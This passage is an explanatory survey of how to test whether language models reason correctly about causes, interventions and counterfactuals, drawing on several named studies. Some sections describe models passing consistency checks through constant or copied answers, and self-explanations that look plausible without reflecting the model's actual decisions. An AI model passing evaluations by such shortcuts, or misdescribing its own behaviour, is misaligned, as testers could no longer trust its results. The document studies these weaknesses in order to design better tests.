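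Good scores on all three axiom measures would not rule out a false model either. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used these measures on their own program for editing chest X-rays, and warned that good scores do not show that a counterfactual is identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer. The earlier pair of models, in which T is a cause set by a coin flip, shows why. Both return Y = −0.3 if T stays at 0, and again if T changes to 1 and back. Both score perfectly on composition, reversibility and effectiveness, but they give different values for what Y would have been had T been 1.

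### The causal hierarchy theorem

The chocolate example illustrates the causal hierarchy theorem, the earlier result that separates seeing, doing and imagining. For a given SCM, doing *collapses* to seeing if every SCM with the same observed variables and observational probabilities also has the same interventional probabilities. Imagining collapses to doing if every SCM with the same observed variables and interventional probabilities also has the same counterfactual probabilities. The theorem is that the SCMs for which either collapse occurs have measure zero, so an SCM picked at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

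For every SCM with two or more variables, another SCM produces identical observations but different results under some intervention, so seeing never fully determines doing. Doing can fully determine imagining in special cases, such as when a coin flip sets X and Y is a copy of X.

Suppose a clinic has four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if everyone had to take it? |
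| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At one clinic, half of the patients who take a treatment recover, and so do half of those who don't. Treating everyone would still raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters, because some patients who now go untreated would recover. A second clinic has identical records, but its treatment has no effect. A model that always answers 0.5 when asked for the recovery rate if everyone were treated would be right about the second clinic and wrong about the first, and it cannot tell from the records which clinic it is dealing with.

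The theorem therefore limits what a tester can conclude from checks that use only observed rates and the rules that hold in every causal model. A full set of answers for either clinic would pass all of these checks, no matter how many questions the tester added. This limit may not apply if the tester also knows the causal graph, as in the hospital example.

The theorem also does not show that language models must fail at questions about interventions, since their training text contains reports of experiments. An article reporting that a treatment raised recovery from 50% to 70% in a trial gives a model words to predict, but also information about the effect of an intervention. Pearl once dismissed large models as "castles in the air", according to Zečević and colleagues. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), he accepted that the restrictions between levels no longer hold for them "because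 the data is text", which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* suggests another way causal reasoning could arise from text. People learn about causes by trying things out, and a model that imitates their writing picks up how they make decisions as well as what they know. This is a guess, and the commenter gives no test of it.

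Neither point helps when nobody has run the relevant trial and nothing in the training text settles the causal structure, because several answers are then compatible with that text.

### Are language models "causal parrots"?

Zečević and colleagues also accept that text contains causal facts, which they call a loophole in the theorem, but they do not think that using it amounts to understanding. We can learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many places or by reading Wikipedia. They suggest that learning it from measurements is what we mean by understanding. A language model learns it by reading, so they call the model a "causal parrot" that recites what it has read when it answers correctly.

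They formalize this idea with a meta SCM, a causal model whose variables encode facts about another causal model. For chocolate and Nobel prizes, the ordinary model has variables such as wealth and chocolate consumption. Their meta SCM has one variable, the ordinary model's causal graph. Anyone who sees that graph can work out that forcing people to eat chocolate would not affect the number of laureates, so an observation in the meta SCM answers a question about an intervention in the ordinary model. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is only because the fact was in its training data and giving it was the best way to reduce training error.

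Proving this would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text and showing that its facts are the best predictions, which Zečević and colleagues consider infeasible or at least extremely difficult. Their experiments address the easier question of whether models give such facts as answers.

One experiment compared GPT-3 with a program that did no reasoning and only found the most similar statement in a database of causal facts. Both were tested on every pair of variables in six known causal graphs. The program's graphs were more accurate than GPT-3's for driving and cancer, where the database contained relevant facts, and less accurate for some other subjects. This supports the parrot account for familiar causes and effects, because looking up a stored fact was enough to match or beat GPT-3.

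Another of their experiments supports it less well. They told models that one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, then asked whether the first causes the third. They also included chains with a missing link. Six of the questions used only invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 got none of the six right, while GPT-4, a 2023 model, got all six right without worked examples, although it could hardly have read what these invented things cause. GPT-4 may have learned the general pattern from text, but applying a pattern to new cases is different from reciting a fact.

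The conjecture is even harder to reconcile with Potash's results, because most of his models correctly calculated interventional probabilities for invented laboratories from numbers in the prompt. The models' training data may have included textbook explanations of back-door adjustment, but a defender of the parrot view who relies on this gives up the claim that the data contained the answer itself.

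The most direct evidence comes from *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, in which Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style network from scratch on data from linear structural causal models (SCMs), solely to predict the next token. For some SCMs, the training data included the results of interventions but no examples of counterfactual reasoning. The network could still answer counterfactual questions about these SCMs, so it must have combined what it had learned about each one with a general method for counterfactuals. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also decoded the network's internal representation of an SCM from its activations. When they altered that representation, the network's answers changed as predicted.

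This result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data included interventions. It shows that next-token prediction can teach a model to do more than repeat its training data, at least for simple linear systems. It does not show that commercial language models have learned to reason about medicine or economics in the same way.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Zečević and colleagues note that people, too, usually recall that it is colder at higher altitudes rather than consult measurements. They count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. By that definition, a model that only recites memorized text is causal about everything it recites correctly. A more useful question for a tester is whether the model still answers correctly when no text could have given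 it the answer, which experiments can settle.

### What each remedy stops

A tester can make it harder to pass without getting the causes right, but different remedies work against different ways of passing.

| Remedy | Answers that never change | Copied answers | A coherent but false model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Require an effect of known size | Stops them | Does not reliably stop them | Stops it only if it has that effect wrong |
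| Hide earlier answers | No help | Stops them | No help |
| Report accuracy beside agreement | Exposes them if the right answers vary | Exposes them if they are wrong | Exposes it where the right answers are known |

In the hospital battery, the constant answerer has a residual of 0.20 on the check that requires an effect of 0.20. The check needs to specify the direction and size of the effect, because the hospital with the arrow reversed implies an effect of −0.04, which would satisfy a tester who asked only for a nonzero effect. Even checking the exact size would miss some false models, because the earlier model that underestimated the number of severely ill patients got the effect right but both recovery rates wrong.

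Requiring the middle answer to change does not stop a model from copying its first answer, because the Llama response did change its middle answer before returning to 55. To prevent copying, the tester has to hide the first answer from the model, as Lin and colleagues do in the slower version of their check. This version takes three separate calls to the model and complicates training, so they recommend it only where shortcuts are a serious concern.

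If a test makes a change and then reverses it in separate calls, the last prompt may repeat the original question word for word. A model that chooses its words without randomness would then give the same answer both times, whether or not it could reason about interventions. The tester can avoid this by including both the change and its reversal in the last prompt, so that the model has to work out that they cancel.

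Checking accuracy can reveal errors that checking agreement alone misses. The answers from the answerer with the arrow reversed agree with each other completely, but they are off by 0.12 on recovery both with and without the drug. The constant answerer is off by 0.10 on each. It again does better on these two measures, even though its answers would lead the hospital to conclude that the drug does nothing.

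A model can also score well on other tests by always giving the same answer. On Zečević and colleagues' 20 questions about causal chains, always answering "yes" scores 75%. Worked examples raised the score of Luminous, an older Aleph Alpha model, from 50% to exactly 75%, but also made it more inclined to give the same answer to every question. Zečević and colleagues did not count this as better understanding. To guard against constant answers, a tester can use equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions or report the best score that a constant answer could achieve. In the hospital example, the tester should score the estimated effect as well as the two recovery rates.

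Reporting accuracy also requires an answer key, but partial knowledge is sometimes enough. Even if nobody knows how much a higher price would reduce a product's sales, the tester may be confident that it would reduce them, and can then detect a language model that gives the same answer whatever the price. A language model that relies on a false causal model would still pass if it got the direction right, and the tester could then try questions held back from the original test.

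## Does re-querying at untested settings close the gap?

In an off-grid re-query, the tester asks a new question at a setting outside the grid and compares the answer with what the earlier answers imply. This can expose answers that fit together only at the settings tested, because a language model that memorised its answers to the battery, or worked them out one at a time, may have no prepared answer to a question the battery left out. Without an answer key, a re-query can't expose a language model that reasons correctly from a false causal model, because its new answers will fit its old ones.

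### What the earlier answers imply

The procedure is short:

1. Ask every question in the grid in a fresh context and average the replies.
2. Work out what the averages imply for settings outside the grid, and write those figures down.
3. Choose some of these settings and ask about them, again in fresh contexts.
4. Compare the new answers with the implied ones, allowing for sampling noise.

Suppose the grid covered only recovery if every patient gets the drug (0.70) and if nobody does (0.50). The tester now asks what would happen if the hospital gave the drug to a random 30% of patients and withheld it from the rest. The earlier answers imply

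0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.56

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call a random policy of this kind a mixed intervention, which performs each of several interventions with a set probability. The calculation needs no causal graph, but it assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery.

The prompt has to include the word "random". In this hospital, treating any 30% of patients would give the same recovery rate, because the drug adds 0.20 to everyone's chance of recovery. If it instead added 0.40 for severely ill patients and nothing for the others, treating a random 30% would still give a recovery rate of 0.56, but giving all of those doses to severely ill patients would give 0.62.

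A joint intervention sets two variables at once. The tester asks about recovery if every patient got the drug and some outside force also made every patient severely ill, then asks the same with every patient mildly ill. The right answers are 0.5 and 0.9. Half the patients are severely ill now, so the two answers should average to the earlier answer for the drug alone:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

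This relies on two facts from the graph: the drug does not change severity, and nothing hidden affects both severity and recovery. The fully confused answerer passed the earlier averaging check by using its own wrong figure for severity. It fails here by 0.12, because the weights now come from the prompt. It would pass the random 30% question if it answered 0.61, the weighted average of its wrong answers of 0.58 and 0.62. (The constant answerer agrees with itself on both.)

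Combinations are worth testing because effects can interact. Mayne and colleagues criticise most earlier tests of models' explanations for varying one concept at a time, which can miss such interactions. If, in a model's answers, two drugs each raise recovery to 0.70 when given alone, those answers do not determine what happens when patients take both.

The tester can also change a mechanism without fixing the variable. Suppose the doctors reverse their policy and give the drug to 90% of mildly ill patients and 10% of severely ill ones. The four recovery rates in the original table imply that 430 of the 500 patients who now take the drug will recover, or 0.86 instead of 0.58. A model that treats 0.58 as a fixed property of the drug will get this wrong. Overall recovery stays at 0.60. These figures hold only if the equations for severity and recovery stay the same. The question also reveals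 part of the graph, since doctors cannot base treatment on an illness that the treatment causes. Richens and Everitt note that, in general, changes of this kind cannot be defined without knowing the graph, because they might create a loop.

New values of a variable are the hardest case. Suppose the drug comes in doses, and the grid included only 0 mg and 100 mg, for which the model answered 0.50 and 0.70. The tester can't infer anything about 50 mg from these answers without assuming something about the shape of the dose-response curve.

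| Assumption about the dose | Recovery allowed at 50 mg |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 to 1 |
| More of the drug never lowers recovery | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| The same, and each extra milligram helps no more than the last | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Recovery rises in a straight line | 0.60 |

The tester can state one of these assumptions in the prompt. Without it, an answer of 0.45 for 50 mg doesn't contradict the model's other answers, since some drugs do harm at one dose and help at another.

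### Having the model write down its causal model

Each re-query tests one more setting. If a language model instead writes out a complete causal model, a program can calculate the causal model's predictions for as many interventions as the tester likes. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses this idea in a test of 1,300 problems.

Each problem comes from a small SCM with 6 to 10 yes-or-no variables. Three have no causes in the SCM, and each of the others follows a noise-free logical formula, such as "X4 is true if X1 is true and X2 is false". In the basic version, the prompt contains 8 to 11 tables, each showing 10 to 12 cases under one intervention or none. The language model has to write a formula for every variable that has causes. The program then runs these formulas under the interventions in the prompt and eight that the prompt left out. It holds forced variables at their forced values,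 copies the variables without causes from the table and calculates the rest. A formula gets credit if it behaves correctly, however it is written.

The prompt gives the causal order of the variables in one version and hides most of it in another. The table shows the share of 250 problems on which each system reproduced every table in the prompt, and the share on which it also reproduced all eight unseen tables.

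| System | Order given: prompt | Order given: prompt and unseen | Order hidden: prompt | Order hidden: prompt and unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Search program | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |

With the order given, GPT-5.4's solutions reproduced everything in the prompt on 153 problems, but only 86 of those solutions also worked under the unseen interventions. A tester who checked only the interventions in the prompt would have passed all 153.

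Many of the other 67 solutions were probably reasonable. The last row shows results for a conventional program that searches for formulas matching every table in the prompt. It nearly always found some, but about 40% of those also failed under the unseen interventions. Several causal models often fit the same prompt, so a solver could pick the wrong one without making a reasoning error. A failed re-query is therefore evidence of bad reasoning only if the information in the prompt determined the answer.

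Batzoglou then gave 100 of the problems fuller evidence in two stages. The first stage added three or four tables to each problem, which raised the tables' average coverage of relevant input combinations from 89% to 98%. The second stage raised coverage to 100%, then added tables to rule out every wrong causal model that the language models or two conventional programs had found.

| GPT-5.4 on the 100 problems | Reproduced the prompt | Also reproduced the unseen tables |
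| --- | --- | --- |
| Order given, first stage | 63 | 53 |
| Order given, second stage | 53 | 53 |
| Order hidden, first stage | 43 | 33 |
| Order hidden, second stage (99 problems scored) | 43 | 43 |

After the second stage, every language-model solution that reproduced the whole prompt also worked under all the unseen interventions. Re-querying would have added nothing at that point, because the grid had become demanding enough. Batzoglou's searches were limited, so they don't prove that only one causal model remained possible.

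With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 reproduced the prompt 62 times on the original versions of these 100 problems, but only 43 times after the extra tables were added. The tables ruled out lucky solutions but also made the prompts longer, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at medium effort, and no language model could use tools. A current model that can run code could write its own search program, so these scores are weak evidence of what such a model could do.

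The models did much better when they were given a working causal model and asked to write a different one that also fit the prompt, then name an intervention that would distinguish the two. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 96% of problems when the order was given and 84% when it was hidden. Language models can therefore propose informative questions about untested settings even when they cannot reliably solve the original problem.

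### What good choices under every change would show

One argument for causal understanding starts from performance at all possible settings. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment and makes one choice. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls below the best possible average. They proved that in almost every such environment, an agent with zero regret under a very large set of changes to the environment must have learned the causal graph, and the probabilities that go with it, for all the variables that affect the payoff. An observer can recover both from the agent's choices alone. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model has an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and it may omit arrows for weak effects.

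An agent's bets can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent wins £1 for correctly predicting whether a patient will recover. Every patient gets the drug, but with probability q some outside force prevents recovery. The chance of recovery is 0.70 × (1 − q), so the agent should switch to betting against recovery once q passes about 0.29. An observer who sees it switch there can calculate 0.5/(1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.70 without asking it for a probability. If it switches at 0.25 instead, the observer will calculate 0.67. The early switch costs the agent at most 5p per bet on average, so in this case a small regret means a small error. The proof extends this method by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best choice changes.

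The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions on the environment. These either fix a variable or change its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 10 to everyone's blood pressure.
- The agent knows which change has happened.
- Its choice does not affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff.
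- The best choice differs between some environments.
- The observer knows how the payoff depends on the choice and the environment.

"Almost every" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose choices do affect the environment.

A battery of text questions does not meet these conditions. There are infinitely many mixtures, because q can take any value between 0 and 1, and a model that answers 40 questions correctly might fail the next one. Agreement among the answers also puts no limit on regret, because regret depends on what actually happens. The answerer with the arrow reversed, for example, would lose money on bets about the real hospital. The theorem therefore supports testing whether a model makes good choices under many changes, rather than whether its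 answers agree. Richens and Everitt expect good performance under fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much a particular battery would reveal.

The theorem also does not settle whether language models are causal parrots. Richens and Everitt use "learned a causal model" to mean that the agent's choices carry the same information as such a model, so an enormous table listing the best choice under every possible change would qualify.

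### When a tester can stop asking

A finite number of questions can give a guarantee about untested interventions if the tester limits both the causal models and the interventions under consideration. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. Their procedure finds an intervention on which two candidates disagree, performs it on the real system and discards every candidate that the result contradicts. It scores each intervention by how far it departs from what the tester observed, and stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention up to a chosen score. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining ones must agree with it on all those interventions, including untested ones.

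For a language model, the candidates would be the causal models it might be using to answer. Suppose the tester considers only the correct model of the hospital and the one with the arrow reversed. Asking what fraction of severely ill patients would recover with the drug wouldn't distinguish them, because both give 0.5. Asking what fraction of patients would be severely ill if everyone got the drug would, because one gives 0.5 and the other 0.8.

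Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on small image-recognition networks, not language models. Each image contained three handwritten digits. If the first digit was below 5, the network had to report whether the second was at least 5. Otherwise, it had to report whether the third was at least 5. In the images available to the tester, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could answer correctly every time by using color instead of shape. The permitted interventions were recoloring a digit or replacing it with another.

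With a medium limit on cost, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. The total cost was 4.0, compared with 5.3 for choosing at random among interventions that separated some candidates and 33.9 for choosing at random among all interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues tried every permitted intervention and found that the surviving candidates' predictions were always within the tolerance when the true model was among the candidates.

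The guarantee fails if the true model is missing from the candidates. Three of the networks had a hidden second route for information about the first digit that none of the candidates included. When the permitted interventions included changes to the network's internal reading of that digit, and the cost limit was higher, 97% of runs on these networks ended with a false guarantee. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about those changes, so the procedure never tested it.

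This could easily happen with a language model. The partly confused answerer would correctly answer 0.5 to the question about severity. The tester would keep the correct hospital, discard the other and conclude that the answerer gives 0.70 for recovery if everyone gets the drug, when it actually gives 0.58. No single causal model produces all of its answers, so no candidate on the tester's list could have matched them all.

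The remedy is to choose some questions at random, including ones on which the candidates agree. In the image experiment, 20 random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Khanzadeh and colleagues give a formula for the number of tests needed. If the surviving candidates are wrong on a share ρ of permitted interventions, ln(1/β)/ρ random tests will detect the error with probability at least 1 − β. A tester needs about 60 tests for a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 5% of permitted interventions.

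When answers are noisy, the procedure needs a tolerance. If each measured answer is within η of the system's true answer, the procedure never discards the true model, and it always finishes over a finite set of interventions if the tolerance is more than 2η. A tester whose averages are accurate to within 0.02 should therefore not try to certify agreement more closely than 0.04.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers also causes a statistical problem. When there are too many candidates to examine, a tester might draw a random sample and choose questions that separate its members. Khanzadeh and colleagues point out that the sampled candidates that survive these questions are then generally no longer a random sample of all the survivors. Suppose the tester draws ten candidates and asks questions until one is left. With only one left, the sample shows no disagreement, although thousands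 of candidates outside it may still conflict. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore draw a fresh sample whenever they estimate how much disagreement remains.

Testers of language models should likewise separate finding errors from estimating how often they occur. Questions chosen because the model seems likely to fail them are good for finding errors, but the failure rate on them will overstate how often the model fails in general. To estimate the general rate, the tester needs a separate set of settings, chosen before seeing any answers.

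### Asking the model which change would flip its answer

A tester can also have the model supply the new setting, for example by asking what share of patients would have to be severely ill for recovery to reach 0.80 if everyone got the drug. The right answer is 25%, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.80. In a fresh context, the tester then describes a hospital where 25% of patients are severely ill, asks for the recovery rate and checks whether the model answers 0.80.

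Researchers have used the same method to study models' descriptions of their own decisions. A model makes a decision, then rewrites the input so that it would have decided differently. Researchers call this rewrite a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It is valid if the model gives the other answer when it sees the new input, and minimal if no smaller change would have worked. Suppose a model rates a man with a blood pressure of 135 as high risk and would switch to low risk at 120. An explanation that names 80 is valid but not minimal, so it isn't very informative, while one that names 130 is invalid because the model would still rate him as high risk.

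Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested validity in seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, a Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

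On school maths problems like this one, only 0% to 13% of the rewrites produced the intended answer in a fresh context. When the models could still see the original question and the request for a rewrite, the range was 17% to 86%, with Mistral Small rising from 0% to 86%. The models had presumably picked up the target number from the earlier conversation, so re-querying in the same context would have been almost useless. The maths test was also unusually strict, because the models had to give an exact number without showing any working. On film reviews, where the answer only had to switch between "positive" and "negative", 42% to 99% of the rewrites produced the intended answer in a fresh context.

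To measure minimality, the tester has to know where the model's answer changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found this by asking each model about every possible case in three datasets of between 1,600 and 1,936 cases each, so no settings were left untested. In one dataset, the model judged whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

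The study covered seven models, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3. When asked only for a change that would flip its answer, o3 always gave one that worked, but it changed far more than needed. It overshot by 16% of the full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house possible in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the average share of changes that flipped the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found an exact smallest change 15% of the time.

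Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its invalid rewrites failed under every wording, so unstable decisions do not explain these failures. In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four options every time, which suggests that its failures did not come from difficulty measuring the size of a change. A more likely explanation is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, a DeepSeek-R1 model often treated the decision as belonging to some other system. However, telling it to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

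Larger models score higher on validity in easier tasks. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, validity rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. The rewrites usually stayed close to the original text. This doesn't contradict the poor results on minimality, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much text changed and did not look for the smallest change that would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is a small edit, but it does not show how favorable a review must be before the model calls it positive.

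When the models first listed the words behind their decision, their rewrites of the text matched people's judgements about the important words more closely but did not flip the models' decisions more reliably. An explanation can therefore look better to a reader without describing the model's behavior any better.

Training may improve these predictions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models for agreement between how they describe their behavior in one context and how they actually behave in another. Karvonen and colleagues found that their training on measured edits carried over to conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, which they had not used in training. That training seemed to give the models no special insight into themselves, but *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports evidence of a different kind of self-knowledge. Models trained to explain themselves predicted their own behavior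 better than they predicted the behavior described in their training examples. Their behavior had drifted during training while the examples stayed the same, so testers have to measure such a model's decisions again after training.

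## Is a hypothetical in a prompt a real intervention?

Suppose a tester has a language model play the hospital's patients instead of calculating their recovery rate. The tester runs this prompt 1,000 times: "You are a patient here, and your doctor has given you the drug. Did you recover?" The prompt leaves out how ill the patient is, so the model has to fill that in. If the model has learned that doctors give the drug mostly to severely ill patients, it may make most of its patients severely ill. Then 58% of them will recover, instead of the 70% expected if everyone were given the drug. Stating that the patient got the drug may therefore give the model information about the patient, which an ideal intervention would not do.

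Researchers disagree about whether a hypothetical in a prompt, such as "suppose the patient is given the drug", counts as an intervention. Some argue that the model treats it as evidence. Others reply that the tester chose the words freely, just as an experimenter assigns a treatment. The first group is mostly talking about intervening on the drug, and the second about intervening on the text of the prompt.

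The dispute matters less for the hospital battery because the prompt supplies the table and the graph and states what the intervention changes, so a model can calculate 0.70 from them. Prompts that ask a model to play a person usually leave nearly everything unstated.

### Prompts as evidence

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model trained only on prediction as a predictor of the texts that people might have collected for its training data. On this account, prompting the model means conditioning on certain words existing in the world. The model uses those words as evidence to infer what kind of world would have produced them, then predicts what comes next.

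These inferences can also be about the past. If we learn that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. In another example, the prompt includes a report that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up there might instead infer that there was an earthquake. An intervention that simply moved him would give no reason to believe either explanation.

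On this account, a tester can condition the model only on a text reporting that the drug was given, not on the drug having been given. One possible remedy is to describe a randomised trial in the prompt. That description is evidence of a randomised trial, so a good predictor should continue it with the results of one. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether their account still fits models trained on human feedback, as most chat models are.

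### When a model's own words count as evidence

A model can make a similar mistake about text it wrote itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's games that leave out what the expert knew learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

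Now the model plays the game itself and picks box 1 at random. Let A be the box it opens and Θ the box with the prize. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in box 1:

P(prize | A=1) = 1 × P(Θ=1 | A=1) + 0 × P(Θ=2 | A=1) = 1

But its choice had nothing to do with where the prize was, so each box is still equally likely to contain it:

P(prize | do(A=1)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

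The model therefore expects a prize whichever box it opens, and finds a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Experience may not correct this mistake. In their second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing, it should divide its odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if it also treats its own choice as an expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, so they end up doubled after a loss.

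Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds each. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on a bad machine in two of the runs and won only five times in one of those. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three.

Language models have this problem because their output becomes part of their input. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is uncertain who wrote a paper and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. Once the name is in its input, the model assigns a higher probability to Maxwell being the author. They prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes such delusions, and small models trained on simple games had fewer of them after retraining. The problem is probably smaller in chat assistants, because much of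 the training that turns a predictor into an assistant uses the model's own outputs.

Chat models can also recognise their own text to some extent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B and four other chat models were more certain of the next word when reading their own replies than when reading another model's. The version of Llama trained only on prediction showed almost no difference. A model that recognises its own words could discount them as evidence, but the study did not test whether models do this. Asking each question in a fresh context at least keeps a wrong answer from affecting the next one.

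### What a price tells a simulated shopper

Shops set prices for reasons, so a price in a prompt can carry a lot of information. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) described 40 supermarket products, such as Coca-Cola and Tylenol, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice Walmart's price. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played the customer.

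They first had the model fill in facts that the prompt had left blank. When the stated price rose, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer remembered paying last time, the price of a rival brand and the number of days before the product expired. In an experiment on price, none of these should change. If a customer sees Coca-Cola at twice the usual price and assumes that its rivals have doubled their prices too, the customer's response does not show the effect of raising Coca-Cola's price alone. In a fuller version of the prompt, the customer's history of buying the product also varied with the price.

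Next, Gui and Toubia asked whether the customer would buy the product, and put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans. The people bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought most at middling prices, even when the price of zero was left out. A very low price may have made the product seem close to its expiry date. But the experiment doesn't show which assumption mattered, and GPT-4o-mini may also have been bad at simulating customers.

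Gui and Toubia blame the prompt's wording, which doesn't make clear whether somebody set the price for an experiment or it just happens to be that high. A tester who uses the same prompt for both cases will get a wrong answer for at least one of them, however good the model is.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to state more facts, so that the model has less to infer. When Gui and Toubia specified the customers' ages, incomes and other characteristics, the results improved but still didn't match the survey. They then fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola at $8.26, which created a new problem. The simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise, whereas real shoppers often don't check the other price. Psychologists use the term "focalism" for this exaggerated attention to whatever a question mentions.

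Adding facts one by one shows the same trade-off. A second group of people took the pricing survey and answered many questions about themselves. When the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person, the predicted purchase rates were off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097. But with 25 facts, the error rose back to 0.203.

Another remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. In a new prompt, Gui and Toubia explained that the price had been drawn at random, gave the range of possible prices and said that the customer didn't know this. Errors fell in every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behavior, so the comparison can't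 show how much of the improvement came from mentioning the random draw.

Three quarters of GPT-4o-mini's error remained when the prompt explained the random draw, so ambiguity was also not its main problem. Training it on the survey answers helped much more. Its error on new types of product was then 0.134 with the original prompt, and 0.113 when the prompts explained the random draw in both training and testing. The explanation mattered more when the training data also included irrelevant records of Amazon purchases. The error was then 0.233 without the explanation, and 0.126 when only the test prompt included it.

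This remedy also has a drawback. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for using language models in psychology, warns that describing the experiment can alter the psychological process the researcher wanted to simulate. For example, the model may predict how customers would respond instead of responding as a customer.

### Checking whether the simulated people have changed

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, looked for the same problem in newer models, including Qwen3-30B, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played people of a stated age and sex. In one experiment, the simulated people answered a political survey question after reading one of two leading statements. In others, they talked to an assistant that either praised or criticised a book or film.

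The researchers then asked about characteristics that the treatment could not have changed, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative controls. For each simulated person, the researchers measured how far the answers differed between the two conditions:

distance = ½ × Σ_z |P(z | A=1, L) − P(z | A=0, L)|

Here A is the condition, L is what the prompt states about the person, and z runs over the possible answers. In the hospital example, severity can serve as the negative control. A model that treats the drug as evidence of severity would describe 80% of patients as severely ill when the prompt says they got the drug and 20% when it says they did not. The distance would be 0.6 instead of zero.

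Most of the models showed substantial distances. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B in the film experiment. Lin, Yun and colleagues suggest that weaker models infer less from context. If so, the problem could be worse in stronger models.

Some of the measured distance is noise, though. With 30 answers per condition, a question with two equally likely answers would show an average distance of about 0.10 even if nothing had changed. With five answers per condition, as for Gemini, it would be about 0.25. Some of the controls were also doubtful, because a leading statement might change the political views a real person reports. Shifts in race or citizenship are better evidence.

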